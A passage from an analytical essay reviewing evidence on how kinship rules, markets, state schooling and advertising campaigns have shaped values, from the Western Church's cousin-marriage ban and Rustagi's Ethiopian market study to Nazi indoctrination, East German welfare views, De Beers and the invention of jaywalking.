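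In Italy, the share of people who used cheques was under 30% in the provinces with the most cousin marriage and over 60% in those with almost none. A doubling of cousin marriage was associated with about 8 fewer bags of donated blood per 1,000 people, compared with an average of 28. The blood donation result held up when Schulz and colleagues allowed for the old boundaries of the kingdoms of Naples and Sicily, so it does not just reflect the difference between north and south.

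The third test used adults who were born in the same European country to mothers from different countries. An extra thousand years of Western Church exposure in the mother's country of origin was associated with differences of 0.16 to 0.29 standard deviations. Since these adults grew up under the same national laws, the difference probably came through their families. In this test, however, exposure to the Eastern Church predicted individualism and lower conformity at least as strongly as exposure to the Western Church did. If the ban on cousin marriage was the important difference between the two churches, the Eastern Church should have had a weaker effect.

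### Kinship and moral systems

In *Kinship, Cooperation, and the Evolution of Moral Systems* (2019), the economist Benjamin Enke extends the argument from trust to morality as a whole. He treats beliefs about gods, moral values and emotions such as shame and guilt as a package that helps a society enforce cooperation. Different family structures should then require different packages. Where relatives depend heavily on one another, people can enforce cooperation within the group through loyalty, shame and revenge. Where family ties are loose, people need rules that also apply to strangers, and guilt that restrains them even when nobody is watching.

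Enke found this pattern in historical and modern data. According to VoxEU's *The coevolution of kinship systems, cooperation, and culture*, societies with loose ancestral kinship trust broadly and have moral values centred on individual harm and rights, but place no special emphasis on helping group members in need. This contrast closely resembles moral argument theory's division between individualizing and binding arguments. How open people are to one kind of argument relative to the other may therefore depend partly on how their ancestors organised families.

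Neither package is obviously better. Jonathan Beauchamp, who worked with Schulz on the Church study, says in *Mapping the end of incest and dawn of individualism* (2019) that there are trade-offs, since a close family also provides a financial safety net.

### Evidence closer to an experiment

Traders may prefer places where people are already honest, in which case honesty would explain the markets. The best recent attempt to get around this problem is *Market Exposure, Civic Values, and Rules* (Rustagi 2024, revised 2025), a study of part of the Arsi Oromo homeland in Ethiopia. The Arsi had no trading centres before Emperor Menelik conquered them in the late nineteenth century. Menelik built military camps on ground that was easy to defend. Soldiers and their families created a demand for goods, and after Menelik died in 1913 the camps turned into marketplaces. As a result, some Arsi settlements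 happened to be an hour's walk from a livestock market and others five hours.

In Rustagi's experiment, 720 people played a game in anonymous pairs. Each received six birr, Ethiopia's currency, and could put any amount into a common pot, which grew by half before the two players shared it equally. Players got back only 0.75 birr for each birr they contributed, but if both contributed everything, each ended up with nine. Players stated how much they would contribute for every amount the other might give. Rustagi scored each person by the correlation between the two amounts. Someone who always gave nothing scored 0, and someone who gave more whenever the other did scored 1.

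Rustagi compared members of the same clan who used the same market. Living 1.1 hours further from the market lowered the score by 0.18, from an average of about 0.5. It also reduced the time people spent guarding their community's shared forest by about 6 hours a month, from an average of 28.

The reason seems to be what people trade. A buyer can't easily tell whether a cow is healthy. Far from the livestock market, people buy animals from acquaintances who have a reputation to protect, but near it they buy from strangers and have to rely on honesty and reciprocity. Distance to other markets, which sell goods that are easier to check, had no effect on cooperation, even though people who lived further from those markets also visited them less and were poorer. This is evidence against the idea that any kind of commerce makes people more cooperative.

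Rustagi did not assign people to settlements, so cooperative families could have moved closer to the markets. Rustagi argues that the settlements are older than the markets and that people rarely moved, partly because they believed their ancestral land gave them spiritual protection. The study is good evidence that living near markets made people more cooperative, but it covers only one type of market in one small region.

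*Market Participation and Moral Decision-Making* (Agneman and Chevrot-Bianco, 2023) compares residents within 13 villages in Greenland, where some people earn their living through the market and others still depend heavily on hunting and fishing. According to Marginal Revolution's *The Invisible Hand Increases Trust, Cooperation, and Universal Moral Action* (2022), the 543 participants rolled a die in private and reported the number, with higher numbers earning them more. In some versions, a lower report benefited another person. People who took part in the market cheated less, and Lund University reports that they made less distinction between their own community and outsiders. Neighbours share the same climate, school and local government, so these cannot explain the difference. But people were not randomly assigned to hunting or wage work, and honest people may find it easier to keep a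 job.

Enke (2023), in *Market exposure and human morality*, used a much larger sample, the folklore of 943 pre-industrial societies. Enke built a market index by counting how many of 30 concepts related to trade and money appeared in each society's tales, then compared it with the frequency of moral concepts. An increase of one standard deviation in the index was associated with an increase of 0.40 in universalism, the emphasis on ideas such as justice and equality over ideas such as family and obedience. The relationship also appeared between societies less than 100 kilometres apart.

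Enke then estimated the effect using only the differences in market exposure that can be predicted from geographical features, such as closeness to old trade routes or to areas with varied vegetation, where neighbours had different goods to exchange. A society's moral values are unlikely to have determined either. These estimates for universalism were between 1.3 and 1.8, about three to four times the original figure. Errors in the folklore data could have made the original estimate too low. The geographical estimates could also be too high if trade routes changed morality in other ways, such as by bringing missionaries.

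Random assignment would avoid most of these difficulties. In *Markets and Morality*, Chen and Reinhart randomly assigned workers in several countries to different market conditions. In low-income countries, making workers compete for pay strengthened their commitment to moral rules, especially towards outsiders. Competition increased donations by productive workers but decreased donations by less productive ones. However, a pay scheme is only a small part of a market economy. In *Markets and the Making of 'Modern' Sensibilities*, Jaravel, Ngoma and colleagues (2022) planned a closer test in the Democratic Republic of the Congo. A local organisation there gives people in remote villages a weekly motorbike ride to a city market and randomises the order in which villages join. The trial's registration lists the programme as unfinished and includes no public data.

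### Neighbours, reverse causes and coarse records

Societies that share ancestors or borrow from each other are not independent pieces of evidence, a difficulty known as Galton's problem. Suppose a study covers 140 countries in 14 groups of ten. Church exposure is the same throughout each group, and the psychological scores of any two countries in a group have a correlation of 0.5. The 140 countries then provide only as much information as about 25 independent ones. The true margin of error is 2.3 times the one calculated by treating all 140 as independent, so many results that look strong could be due to chance.

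All the large studies try to correct for this. Enke's folklore study adjusts for similarities within 75 language groups, and Schulz and colleagues adjust for geographical closeness and shared ancestry between countries. The main results hold after these corrections. The corrections rely on assumptions about how similarity spreads, so I would not treat them as conclusive, but the comparisons within countries and villages show effects in the same direction and depend much less on those assumptions.

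Causation could also run the other way. People who already trusted strangers may have built more markets, and the Church may have imposed its rules most successfully where clans were already weakening. Henrich and colleagues accept part of this, since they think markets and norms of fairness developed together. Enke likewise claims only that some of the link runs from markets to morality. Schulz and colleagues reply that historical accidents influenced where the Church spread. They also reran the regional analysis 40 ways, controlling for factors such as Roman roads, medieval universities and population density in the year 500. Every result went in the predicted direction, and 34 were statistically significant. Still, they say the causal links are difficult to establish beyond dispute without a decisive natural experiment.

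The historical records are also coarse. A single code in the atlas may stand for the marriage customs of millions of people, and the presence of a bishop doesn't show that local families obeyed the Church. To cover the whole world, Schulz and colleagues extended the atlas's 1,291 populations to 7,651 using the family tree of languages, a method that may make related peoples look more alike than they were. Enke's word counts ignore context, so a tale that mocks generosity counts the same as one that praises it. Random errors like these usually hide a relationship instead of creating one, but errors that follow regional lines could create one.

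Attempts to repeat the findings have had mixed results. The 2010 games confirmed the earlier link between markets and offers in the Ultimatum Game, using ten new populations and a better measure of market integration. In the Church study, the importance people placed on behaving properly had no relationship with Church exposure or kinship. Within countries, individualism had no statistically significant relationship with cousin marriage. Evidence for the opposite view, that markets corrupt morals, has also been challenged. Rustagi notes that a well-known laboratory experiment seemed to show markets eroding moral values, but that later researchers attributed the result to repeated play.

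The evidence that markets can affect how people treat strangers is fairly strong, because it comes from quite different methods. It is plausible but less certain that medieval marriage rules still affect Europeans, and least certain that their effect came mainly from weakening kinship.

### What remains of a natural direction

These findings are compatible with a shared human nature. A purely selfish player would give nothing in the Dictator Game, yet even the least generous population gave away about a quarter of the money on average. People in all 48 societies that Strimling and colleagues examined relied more on harm and fairness than on binding concerns. A defender of natural change could therefore argue that human nature sets the direction of change and institutions affect only its speed.

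But speed matters a great deal in moral argument theory, whose equations have conservatives adopt an opinion at a rate proportional to q, the share of liberals in the population. If a history of close kinship left a society with a q of 0.05 instead of 0.5, its conservatives would change their minds a tenth as fast for the same gap between the two groups. A shift that took 30 years elsewhere could take centuries, and new institutions might well redirect it before it finished. If q were zero, the shift would never begin. A forecast of a society's "natural" course would then depend on history of this kind, which was supposed to be irrelevant.

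Researchers also cannot remove the institutions and observe what is left. The family systems that the Western Church replaced also consisted of rules. Schulz and colleagues describe how Zoroastrians in Persia glorified marriage between close relatives, and how Islamic inheritance customs encouraged marriage between the children of two brothers. Even mobile foragers have marriage norms, which tend to spread family ties widely so that people can get help after a local disaster. Everyone whose psychology could be measured grew up under some such system, and there is no reason to call any one of these systems natural.

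Trust among strangers grew by drift in the everyday sense, slowly and without a plan. Yet if these studies are right, part of that growth followed from decisions by bishops worried about incest and, in one part of Ethiopia, from an emperor's choice of hills that were easy to defend. Values can therefore change without a plan, and without anyone arguing for the new ones, because of rules that particular institutions made. If an AI assistant took over most of people's dealings with strangers, it might affect their trust in each other without mentioning trust, and experiments that measure persuasion in conversation would miss the effect.

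## How states, churches and schools set out to shape values

Many rulers and clergy have tried to change people's values on purpose, usually by teaching children, whose views are easier to shape than adults'. The bishops who banned cousin marriage, by contrast, were not trying to make Europeans trust strangers. A baseline that removes only AI's influence keeps the effects of deliberate efforts, so the size of those effects matters.

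### Why rulers wanted schools

In the 1850s, only a small share of the world's children attended primary school. According to Review of Democracy's *Is Education Always a Form of Dominance?* (2025), most did by the 1940s and nearly all by 2000. Two common explanations are that voters demanded schools and that factories needed educated workers. The political scientist Agustina Paglayan argues in *Raised to Obey* that neither fits the dates. According to Education Next's *The Exceptionally Important Role of American Schools*, she found that most state school systems in Europe and the Americas were older than both democracy and industry and typically arose after civil conflict.

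On this account, a revolt convinces a country's elite that the poor are more dangerous than they had seemed and that soldiers cannot always contain them. The elite then sees schools as a good long-term way to secure obedience. The aims could be specific in Prussia, whose schools many other countries copied. Econlib's *Obedience School* quotes Paglayan on a king who worried that peasants who learned too much would leave for the cities. His advisers proposed a separate curriculum for rural schools that would teach children nothing that could help them get a job in a city.

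Paglayan compared school enrolment in countries that had civil wars and countries that did not. In the 12 countries where war broke out under a non-democratic government, about 20% of children were in primary school before it. Within 20 years, enrolment was about 11 percentage points higher than the comparison with peaceful countries would predict. Banking crises had no such effect, so governments were not just responding to any emergency.

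Countries that have civil wars differ from others in many ways, but the pattern also appears within Chile. Rebels from the mining province of Atacama seriously threatened the government in 1859. A year later, Congress passed a national law on primary education, although similar bills had failed in 1843 and 1849. The government then expanded schooling most in Atacama and much less in provinces whose revolts it had easily put down. The schools were probably not a concession to the rebels, because they wanted the Church out of state affairs and the new curriculum included Christian doctrine.

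In 1828, François Guizot praised Europe's rival principles as the source of its liberty, but when he became France's education minister a few years later, he apparently wanted fewer competing influences in classrooms. In 1833, after two years of popular unrest, he secured a law that required towns to maintain a primary school. It also set a national curriculum with moral and religious instruction. He thought that people who learned as children to respect the sovereign and the law would keep the peace as adults. Enrolment rose from 32% in 1832 to 71% by 1848.

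Governments had other motives too. Some wanted patriotic soldiers or skilled workers, and several communist governments expanded schooling to help the poor people who supported them. A Cato Institute review of Paglayan's *Raised to Obey* calls the historical evidence powerful but suggests that she may blame indoctrination for too much of what happens in schools today. Her evidence also concerns what rulers wanted and does not show that their schools made anyone obedient.

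### French peasants and American Catholics

In *Peasants into Frenchmen* (1976), the historian Eugen Weber described a case in which schools seem to have achieved much of what the state hoped for. He used official figures from 1863 to estimate that about a quarter of France's population lived in places where people did not speak French. Between 1870 and 1914, village schools taught French along with a shared history and geography. Some teachers punished children for speaking Breton or another local language by making them carry a token until they caught a classmate doing the same. By the First World War, most of these children's families thought of themselves as French.

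Weber gave schools only part of the credit. Roads, railways and military service also connected villages to the rest of the country, and he argued that peasants accepted schooling once it became useful to them. Parents who wanted a child to get a railway job had good reason to favour French lessons, whatever the minister intended. Cantoni, Chen and colleagues (2017) point out in *Curriculum and Ideology* that the effect of a curriculum is generally hard to isolate in historical cases, because new curricula tend to arrive alongside other changes that could also shift people's views.

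Churches ran schools for similar reasons, sometimes in opposition to the state. In the United States, many public schools were Protestant in practice and openly hostile to Catholics. Catholics responded by building their own schools, which according to the Cato Institute enrolled more than 12% of American schoolchildren at their peak in the mid-1960s. The figure shows how many families rejected the values they associated with public schools, but not how much Catholic schools changed their pupils. The Catholic response also shows that one attempt to shape children can provoke another, since Catholic schools aimed to shape their pupils' beliefs too.

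### A new politics textbook in China

Between 2004 and 2010, the Chinese government introduced new high-school textbooks province by province. It wanted the politics textbook to change students' views on subjects from democracy to the environment, and published documents saying so. Students who entered high school in the first year of the new curriculum used entirely different books from those who had entered a year earlier. Cantoni and colleagues used this difference to estimate the textbook's effect on students' views.

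Researchers surveyed nearly 2,000 students at Peking University and compared changes between year groups in provinces that had switched to a new textbook with changes in provinces that had not. Suppose average trust in officials rises from 3.0 to 3.3 between two year groups where the textbook changed, and from 3.0 to 3.1 where it stayed the same. The estimated effect of the new textbook is then the difference between the two increases, 0.2. This method removes the influence of lasting differences between provinces and of any shift in opinion that affects a whole generation.

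| What the government wanted | What happened |
|---|---|
| More trust in officials | Trust rose, and students thought bribery less common |
| A belief that China is democratic | More students held it |
| Caution about unrestricted democracy | It increased, but a follow-up survey gave a quite different result |
| Scepticism about free markets | It increased |
| A Chinese identity shared across ethnic groups | Small changes in the intended direction, which could be due to chance |
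| More concern for the environment | Small changes in the opposite direction, which could be due to chance |

The clear effects were about 10 to 20% of a standard deviation. Cantoni and colleagues also calculated persuasion rates. A persuasion rate is the share of students who adopted a view because of the new curriculum, among those who would not otherwise have held it. The median rate was 8%, though the rate was above 20% for more than a quarter of the questions. If half of all students would have held a view anyway, a rate of 8% would raise the total to 54%. The median is at the top of the 3 to 8% range that earlier research found for the American channel Fox News, but the curriculum's effect took three years of lessons and a textbook that students had to learn for their exams.

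No exam had asked students whether they personally trusted the police, and their answers covered the full range from 1 to 5, which suggests they were not simply repeating what the textbook taught them to say. Their trust in banks, foreign investors and people in general did not change, so the textbook seems to have affected their view of officials specifically. The effects on behaviour were less clear. Students who had used the new book were less likely to have bought stocks or bonds, but their political activity was not measurably different.

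Only 18.6% of the students invited to take the survey responded. Cantoni and colleagues later persuaded 347 of 446 non-respondents to complete it on paper, and the effects went in the same direction for eight of 12 groups of questions. The results may not apply to other young people in China. Peking University's students are unusually good at absorbing a textbook, which would make the effects larger, but they have a reputation for being liberal and critical of the government, which would make the effects smaller.

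The comparison group had studied the government's previous textbook, so the study measures the difference between two official curricula. It does this well, but it does not show what young people would have believed if the state had left the subject alone.

### Growing up under the Nazis

The Nazi government tried much harder. It put racial ideology into the whole school curriculum, made membership of the Hitler Youth compulsory, and spread the same message through films, books and radio. In *Nazi indoctrination and anti-Semitic beliefs in Germany*, Voigtländer and Voth (2015) looked for lasting effects in surveys from 1996 and 2006, with about 5,300 respondents in 264 towns and cities. They counted respondents as committed antisemites if they chose one of the two most hostile answers on a seven-point scale to each of three questions, such as whether Jews have too much influence in the world.

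Among people born outside the 1930s, 3.6% met this definition. The share was 5.8 percentage points higher, or about 9.4%, among those born in the 1930s, after allowing for education and other characteristics. The youngest people in this group were six when the war ended. People born in the 1920s also had more negative views of Jews on average, but the men among them were no more likely to be committed antisemites. Voigtländer and Voth think many of the most fanatical young men had died in the Waffen-SS, which had very high casualties.

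Indoctrination worked best where it agreed with what people already believed, though it had some effect even in towns with no obvious tradition of antisemitism. Voigtländer and Voth measured earlier prejudice by the share of votes that antisemitic parties won between 1890 and 1912. Their estimates imply that being born in the 1930s raised the chance of committed antisemitism by about 4 percentage points in a town where those parties had won no votes, and by about 8 points where they had won 10%.

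This account attributes most of the change to schools, partly by elimination. The numbers of radio subscribers, cinema seats and party members in a town did not predict how much more antisemitic its 1930s generation became, which left schools and youth groups as the most likely causes. But these operated everywhere, so the study could not compare towns with and without them. Children born in the 1930s also lived through bombing, defeat and occupation, which might have made them more hostile to outsiders, though these experiences do not easily explain why the effect was larger where antisemitic parties had done well before 1914.

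The regime's success did not last in the population as a whole. Among people born after 1950, committed antisemitism was only about a third as common as in the 1930s generation. But in towns where the 1930s generation was especially antisemitic, people born after 1945, and even after 1975, were more antisemitic than the town's earlier voting would predict. Voigtländer and Voth (2012), in *(Re-) Shaping Hatred*, also found evidence that parents passed these attitudes to their children.

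### East Germany after reunification

The victors of the Second World War divided Germany without regard to what Germans thought about welfare. East Germans then lived under a communist government for about 45 years, and after reunification in 1990 they lived under the same laws as West Germans. Alesina and Fuchs-Schündeln (2006), in *Good bye Lenin (or not?)*, used this history to test whether a political system changes what people want from the state. A large German household survey asked in 1997 and 2002 who should provide financial security for the unemployed, the sick, families, the old and people who need care.

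In 1997, East Germans were about 15 to 18 percentage points more likely than similar West Germans to want the state to provide for people. The gap was wider among older people, who had lived under communism for longer. East Germans were also more likely to think that social conditions determine how well people do in life, in line with communist doctrine. But Alesina and Fuchs-Schündeln think that people had partly got used to a state that provided for them. The gap therefore measures the effect of the whole system, and only some of it came from deliberate teaching.

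About three million people left East Germany for the West before the Berlin Wall went up in 1961, and those who disliked state control may have been the most eager to leave. Alesina and Fuchs-Schündeln argue that if migration were the only cause of the gap between East and West Germans' views, each person's views would have stayed the same after 1990, but East Germans' views moved towards those of West Germans. Migration therefore cannot explain the whole gap, but it may explain some of the original difference.

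They predicted from the change between 1997 and 2002 that the gap would almost disappear in 20 to 40 years, with about two-thirds of the narrowing coming from people changing their minds and the rest from younger people replacing older ones. When the survey questions were repeated in 2017, the gap had narrowed much more slowly than in the first five years. On help for the sick, it had fallen by only 1.5 points since 2002, to about 10 points, and at that rate would take nearly another century to close. People who answered in all three years showed no clear convergence after 2002, so most of the recent change came from younger people replacing older ones.

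The regime's influence also reached people who never lived under it. Among Germans born in the 1990s, those with an East German parent were more likely to want the state to support families and old people, though not clearly more likely on the other three questions. Being born in the East made no clear difference once parentage was taken into account. West Germans had themselves become more favourable to state support in all five areas, so their views were not a fixed standard to which East Germans could return.

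### When shaping backfires

During and after the First World War, several American states banned German from their schools to make the children of German immigrants more American. In *Backlash* (2020), the economist Vasiliki Fouka compared German Americans who were of school age under the bans with others who were not, and found that the bans had backfired. Those affected were more likely to marry within their ethnic group and to give their children distinctly German names, and less likely to volunteer for the army in the Second World War.

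These measures are more convincing than survey answers because choosing a spouse or joining an army has serious consequences. A government also can't judge its success by whether people comply. The schools did stop teaching German, but the children who lost those lessons came to identify more strongly as German, probably because parents and churches made up for what the schools had removed.

Families could also reinforce what a school taught. Alfons Heck, a former Hitler Youth leader whom Voigtländer and Voth quote, recalled that children had little chance of resisting Nazism unless their parents opposed it, and that few parents did. A government therefore has the most success with values that families already hold or don't much care about. Chinese parents may not have cared much how a textbook described local elections, but German Americans cared a great deal about their language.

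This limits how far a government can instill values, but it also makes it harder to tell which values the government instilled, because the effects of school and family overlap, as they did for Ruth.

### Whether planted values become a people's own

Nobody knows what share of a modern society's values its rulers instilled. Almost every child now goes to school, so researchers have no similar population without schools for comparison. They can compare textbooks or regimes, but this doesn't measure the effect of anything that all schools teach. For example, schools in both East and West Germany taught children to follow a timetable and respect a teacher, so researchers can't measure the effect of those lessons by comparing East and West Germans. The share that rulers instilled could be much larger than the measured effects suggest.

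How long a value lasts after schools stop teaching it depends on how much of it parents pass on. Suppose schools add 8 points of support for some view in each generation, and children also keep half of any extra support their parents had. The extra support eventually levels off at 16 points, because 8 + 16/2 = 16. If the schools stop, it falls to 8 points in the next generation, then 4, then 2. The value could remain noticeable for 75 years after the last lesson, when few people would remember that schools had ever taught it.

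German antisemitism is a strong reason to reject the idea that a value becomes a people's own once it is old enough. VoxEU's *Hatred transformed* reports that towns where people attacked Jews in 1350, during the Black Death, were still more antisemitic than other towns in the 1920s and 1930s. If age were the test, antisemitism would be one of the most authentic values in Germany, and its decline after 1945 would be a departure from the country's natural course.

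A better test is whether people keep a value after institutions stop supporting it, because those who do no longer hold it out of fear or for reward. East Germans' views on welfare pass this test, but so does the antisemitism that some Germans learned as children under the Nazis and still held 60 years after the regime fell.

It seems more reasonable to ask whether the people who inherit a value can find out where it came from, hear serious arguments against it, and give it up without losing their job or their family. Christman and Ammann propose tests like these for individuals, and here they are extended to generations. The children of East Germans do well by this standard. They grew up with competing parties and a free press, so if they still want the state to support the elderly, that view is as much their own as any inherited view can be, even though it has a communist origin.

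Chinese students are less free to openly challenge the values they are taught. They can find other opinions online, but Cantoni and colleagues left multi-party elections out of their survey because the subject is taboo. When people can't openly challenge a value, nobody can tell whether they would keep it if they could.

The great-grandchildren of Breton speakers can criticise France's old school policy and send their own children to schools that teach Breton. But most of them grew up speaking only French, so going back to Breton would take years of effort. A government can leave people free to reject what it instilled in them, yet make the alternative so difficult that few will choose it.

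## How advertising and public relations changed norms

Governments can make children attend school, but companies usually have to buy people's attention and compete for it. Even so, several companies and industries are famous for changing what people consider normal. In each case, the company or industry may have created the norm, or it may have noticed one already spreading and profited from it.

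### The diamond engagement ring

The diamond engagement ring is the usual example of a norm that a company invented. According to The Saturday Evening Post's *Common Threads* (2024), the custom of giving engagement rings reached the United States around the 1840s. The middle classes could afford diamonds after large deposits were discovered in South Africa in the 1870s, and in 1888 mine owners formed De Beers, a cartel, to restrict supply and control prices. Before the First World War, only 10% of the gemstones in American brides' rings were diamonds. Some accounts give the same figure for the 1930s, in which case advertising could explain more of the later increase.

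De Beers hired the advertising agency N. W. Ayer & Son in 1938. In a 1947 plan quoted in Boing Boing's *1982 Atlantic article on the De Beers diamond cartel* (2006), the agency described its task as "a problem in mass psychology" and proposed to make the diamond engagement ring "a psychological necessity". It wanted to influence about 70 million people aged 15 and over, and arranged for lecturers to visit high schools. It also introduced the slogan "A Diamond is Forever" in 1947. By 2013, 75% of American brides wore a diamond engagement ring, according to *How Diamonds Became Forever* (Sullivan, 2013).

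The change in Japan was faster. The Right Jewel's *Put a Ring on it* reports that fewer than 5% of Japanese women who got engaged in 1967, when De Beers began advertising there, had a diamond ring. By 1981, 60% did. Japan had a tradition of arranged marriage, and De Beers promoted the rings as symbols of "new Western values". The country was also growing richer and adopting other Western customs, which probably contributed to the change. De Beers campaigned in Brazil and Germany at the same time, with only limited success, according to a post on a fashion forum, *celebrity engagement wedding rings*.

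The legal scholar Margaret Brinig has proposed another cause for the American custom. A woman could once sue for "breach of promise to marry" if her fiancé broke off their engagement. This protected women who slept with their fiancés, because losing their virginity could make it harder to marry anyone else. States began abolishing the right to sue in 1935. Brinig argues that women then wanted an expensive ring as security, which the man would lose if he left. Friedman notes in *Diamonds, Advertising, DeBeers and Sex* that demand for diamonds in Brinig's data began to rise about 1935, four years before Ayer's campaign. Brinig also compared possible causes statistically for 1935 to 1960. According to Priceonomics, the legal change explained demand better than income, prices or marketing did.

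However, Priceonomics dates the first increase to 1933–34, before any state had changed its law. Recovery from the Great Depression may explain this early increase. Brinig's theory also could explain why couples wanted an expensive pledge, but not why they chose a diamond over a ruby or a gold watch, and an American legal reform can't explain what happened in Japan. It seems likely that couples had their own reasons to want a costly sign of commitment and that Ayer helped make the diamond that sign.

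Historians who have used the agency's records describe something similar. In *Why a Diamond Means Forever*, Pequignot (2019) attributes the campaigns' success to Ayer's ability to adapt its advertisements as American life changed. *Creating an engaging tradition* adds that the advertisements portrayed men as providers and women as dependent consumers, so they may have reinforced existing ideas about marriage while selling a new custom.

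### How crossing the street became jaywalking

In 1910, most Americans thought that city streets were for everyone, including children at play, and that anyone who drove faster than a horse-drawn vehicle was solely responsible for the consequences. *Street Rivals* (Norton, 2007) describes how the motor industry helped to reverse these views within about 20 years.

Traffic accidents probably killed more than 210,000 Americans in the 1920s, and about three-quarters of those who died in cities were pedestrians. In 1923, 42,000 people in Cincinnati, more than a tenth of the population, signed petitions for a law requiring every car to have a device that shut off the engine at 25 miles per hour. Car companies and dealers paid for a large campaign against it, and voters rejected the law by about seven to one. The auto industry concluded that it had to persuade people that streets were for cars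 and that pedestrians were responsible for their own safety.

Motor clubs and some safety campaigners applied the insult "jaywalker" to anyone who crossed the road in the wrong place. A jay was an unsophisticated person from the country, and people at first used "jaywalker" for pedestrians who got in other pedestrians' way. During a safety week in Grand Rapids in 1921, Boy Scouts handed out cards to tell offenders that they were jaywalking. In San Francisco, campaigners pulled pedestrians into mock courtrooms on the street, and in New York a clown playing a jaywalker let a slow-moving Model T hit him repeatedly.

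The industry also influenced the news. The National Automobile Chamber of Commerce, which represented every major manufacturer except Ford, gave newspapers blank forms for recording accidents. It then analysed the completed forms and sent the papers its own statistics. Before newspapers had returned any forms, George Graham, the manufacturer behind the scheme, declared that pedestrians were at fault in most accidents. Within months, a New York traffic magistrate noticed that it had become fashionable to blame jaywalkers for 70 to 90% of accidents. Five large newspapers used the word about as often in 1924 as in all the years up to 1922.

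Los Angeles provides the best evidence that persuasion mattered. Pedestrians had ignored the city's rules, as well as crossings and signs that the local automobile club paid for. When the city adopted a stricter code in 1925, the club persuaded it to delay enforcement and arranged for every radio station to broadcast talks on the subject each night for a week. Police then blew whistles at offenders instead of fining them, so that bystanders would laugh. E. B. Lefferts of the automobile club thought ridicule worked far better than anything else. A year later, a reporter found that pedestrians had learned to obey traffic signals.

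Some historians think public preference mattered more. Scott Bottles argues that people in Los Angeles chose cars because they preferred them to public transport. Norton's evidence doesn't exclude this. Lefferts himself said that the new rules were not hard to sell to a "motor-minded" population, and cars frightened pedestrians off the road whatever anyone called them. Norton also has no comparable city that filled with cars without a campaign. The records do show what the industry intended and how it changed the way newspapers assigned blame. Without its efforts, American cities might still have filled with cars, but perhaps the cars would have been slower and drivers would have received more of the blame for accidents.

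### The Torches of Freedom march

In 1929 Edward Bernays, a pioneer of public relations, was working for the American Tobacco Company, which wanted more women to smoke. According to American Heritage, he consulted the psychoanalyst A. A. Brill, who told him that some women regarded cigarettes as symbols of freedom. Bernays then arranged for ten young women to smoke "torches of freedom" in New York's Easter parade. In his 1965 memoir, he wrote that he had found a way to help break the taboo against women smoking in public.

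Murphree (2015), in *Edward Bernays's 1929 "Torches of Freedom" march*, compared this story with the newspaper coverage. The march got considerable attention, but the coverage was far less celebratory than Bernays claimed, and Murphree concludes that the march's effect was probably smaller too. According to History Today's *Edward Bernays*, some reporters suspected a publicity stunt and others wrote that the smokers had attracted little notice. No report named Bernays or his client. Marketing textbooks still credit the march with encouraging women to smoke in public.

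Women's smoking was controversial long before Bernays's march. *An analysis of the smoking debate ahead of Bernays' "Torches of Freedom"* (Topić, 2021) examines the debate about it in the New York Times from 1870 to 1929. Even by Bernays's own account, Brill told him before the march that some women already associated cigarettes with freedom. Bernays took up that association and publicized it. Of the three commercial cases, this is the clearest example of a company following a change and later getting credit for it.

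### The designated driver

Public-interest campaigns use similar methods. In 1988, the Harvard T.H. Chan School of Public Health launched a campaign to bring the Scandinavian idea of the "designated driver", the member of a group who agrees not to drink, to the United States. The campaign openly aimed to change social norms about driving after drinking. All the major Hollywood studios and three television networks took part. Jay Winsten, who led the campaign and describes it in Harvard Gazette's *Life of the party* (2010), persuaded television producers to work references to designated drivers into programmes such as *Cheers* and *The Cosby Show*.

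According to Winsten's figures, quoted in Now I Know's *How Hollywood and Harvard Partnered to Save Lives*, alcohol-related traffic deaths stood at 23,626 a year when the campaign began and had not fallen since 1985. Four years after it began, they were 25% lower, or about 5,900 fewer a year. Winsten attributes the drop to new laws and policing as well as the campaign, and the figures don't show how much each contributed. The campaign probably contributed something, since few drinkers wanted to kill anyone and it gave the many who needed a way home an easy way to act on that value.

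The public could also find out who was behind it. By January 1989, the New York Times was reporting that television companies had given the idea $100 million of airtime. Readers of the stories about the Easter parade had no such chance to find out that a tobacco company had paid for it.

### What ordinary advertising achieves

Famous campaigns are a poor guide to what advertising usually does. Shapiro, Hitsch and Tuchman (2021), in *TV Advertising Effectiveness and Profitability*, therefore applied one method to 288 of the 500 best-selling brands in a large set of American shop records from 2010 to 2014. In its simplest form, their model is:

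log Q = β log(1 + A) + other factors

Q is the quantity of a product that a store sells in a week. A is the local "stock" of advertising, which is the past year's advertising added up, with less weight on older weeks. An advertisement keeps 90% of its weight after one week and about 35% after ten. The elasticity, β, is roughly the percentage by which sales rise when advertising rises by 1%.

Companies advertise more where and when they expect people to buy, so a simple comparison of advertising and sales would exaggerate advertising's effect. Shapiro and colleagues controlled for each store's usual sales, the season and national trends. The remaining differences in advertising came largely from accidents in how companies buy airtime, such as a slot being unavailable in one city in a particular week. These controls cut the median elasticity from 0.030 to 0.014, so about half of the apparent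 effect seems to have come from advertisers following existing demand.

At the median elasticity, a brand that doubled its advertising would sell about 1% more. The mean elasticity of 0.023 implies an increase of about 1.6%. Two-thirds of the estimates were statistically indistinguishable from zero. If manufacturers earn a margin of 30%, only about a third of the brands gained more from their advertising than they spent on it. Comparing neighbouring counties on opposite sides of the border between two television markets gave almost the same results. Like political advertisements, most product advertisements seem to have small effects.

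The study covered established brands, so its results may not apply to a new product or custom. It also measured competition between products more than how much people wanted them. Coca-Cola's and Pepsi's advertisements might largely cancel each other out while together making people think of soft drinks as part of a normal meal. Shapiro and colleagues found that a leading competitor's advertising had an average effect close to zero, which doesn't support this idea. But their monthly controls remove any change that affects the whole country at once, so the method would miss a gradual national rise in soft drink purchases caused by years of advertising. It would also have trouble detecting any effect of advertising on the slow national adoption of the diamond ring.

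### Remembering only the successes

Reviews of earlier published studies on advertising found average long-run elasticities above 0.15, more than six times the mean that Shapiro and colleagues found. *Generalizable and Robust TV Advertising Effects* (2019), an earlier version of their paper, explains that published results are misleading if researchers or journals tend to discard certain findings.

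The distortion can be large. Suppose the true elasticity is always 0.02, and each study's estimate has a standard error of 0.05. If journals print only positive, statistically significant results, they will print only estimates above about 0.098. About 6% of studies will meet that threshold, and their average estimate will be 0.12, six times the true value. This could happen even if every published researcher did honest and careful work. One set of randomised experiments from the 1980s, which researchers almost certainly did not select for their results, found an average elasticity of only 0.05 for established products.

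Failed campaigns also tend to be forgotten, while successful ones are remembered. De Beers is famous for its success in the United States and Japan, but few people remember that it also tried to sell diamond rings to men in the 1980s and failed. Opponents of the motor industry tried to popularise the term "jay driver", and a newspaper and a traffic official endorsed it, but it didn't last. The American Automobile Association offered $25 for a new insult for reckless drivers, chose "flivverboob", and did little to promote it. Norton found no evidence that the word caught on.

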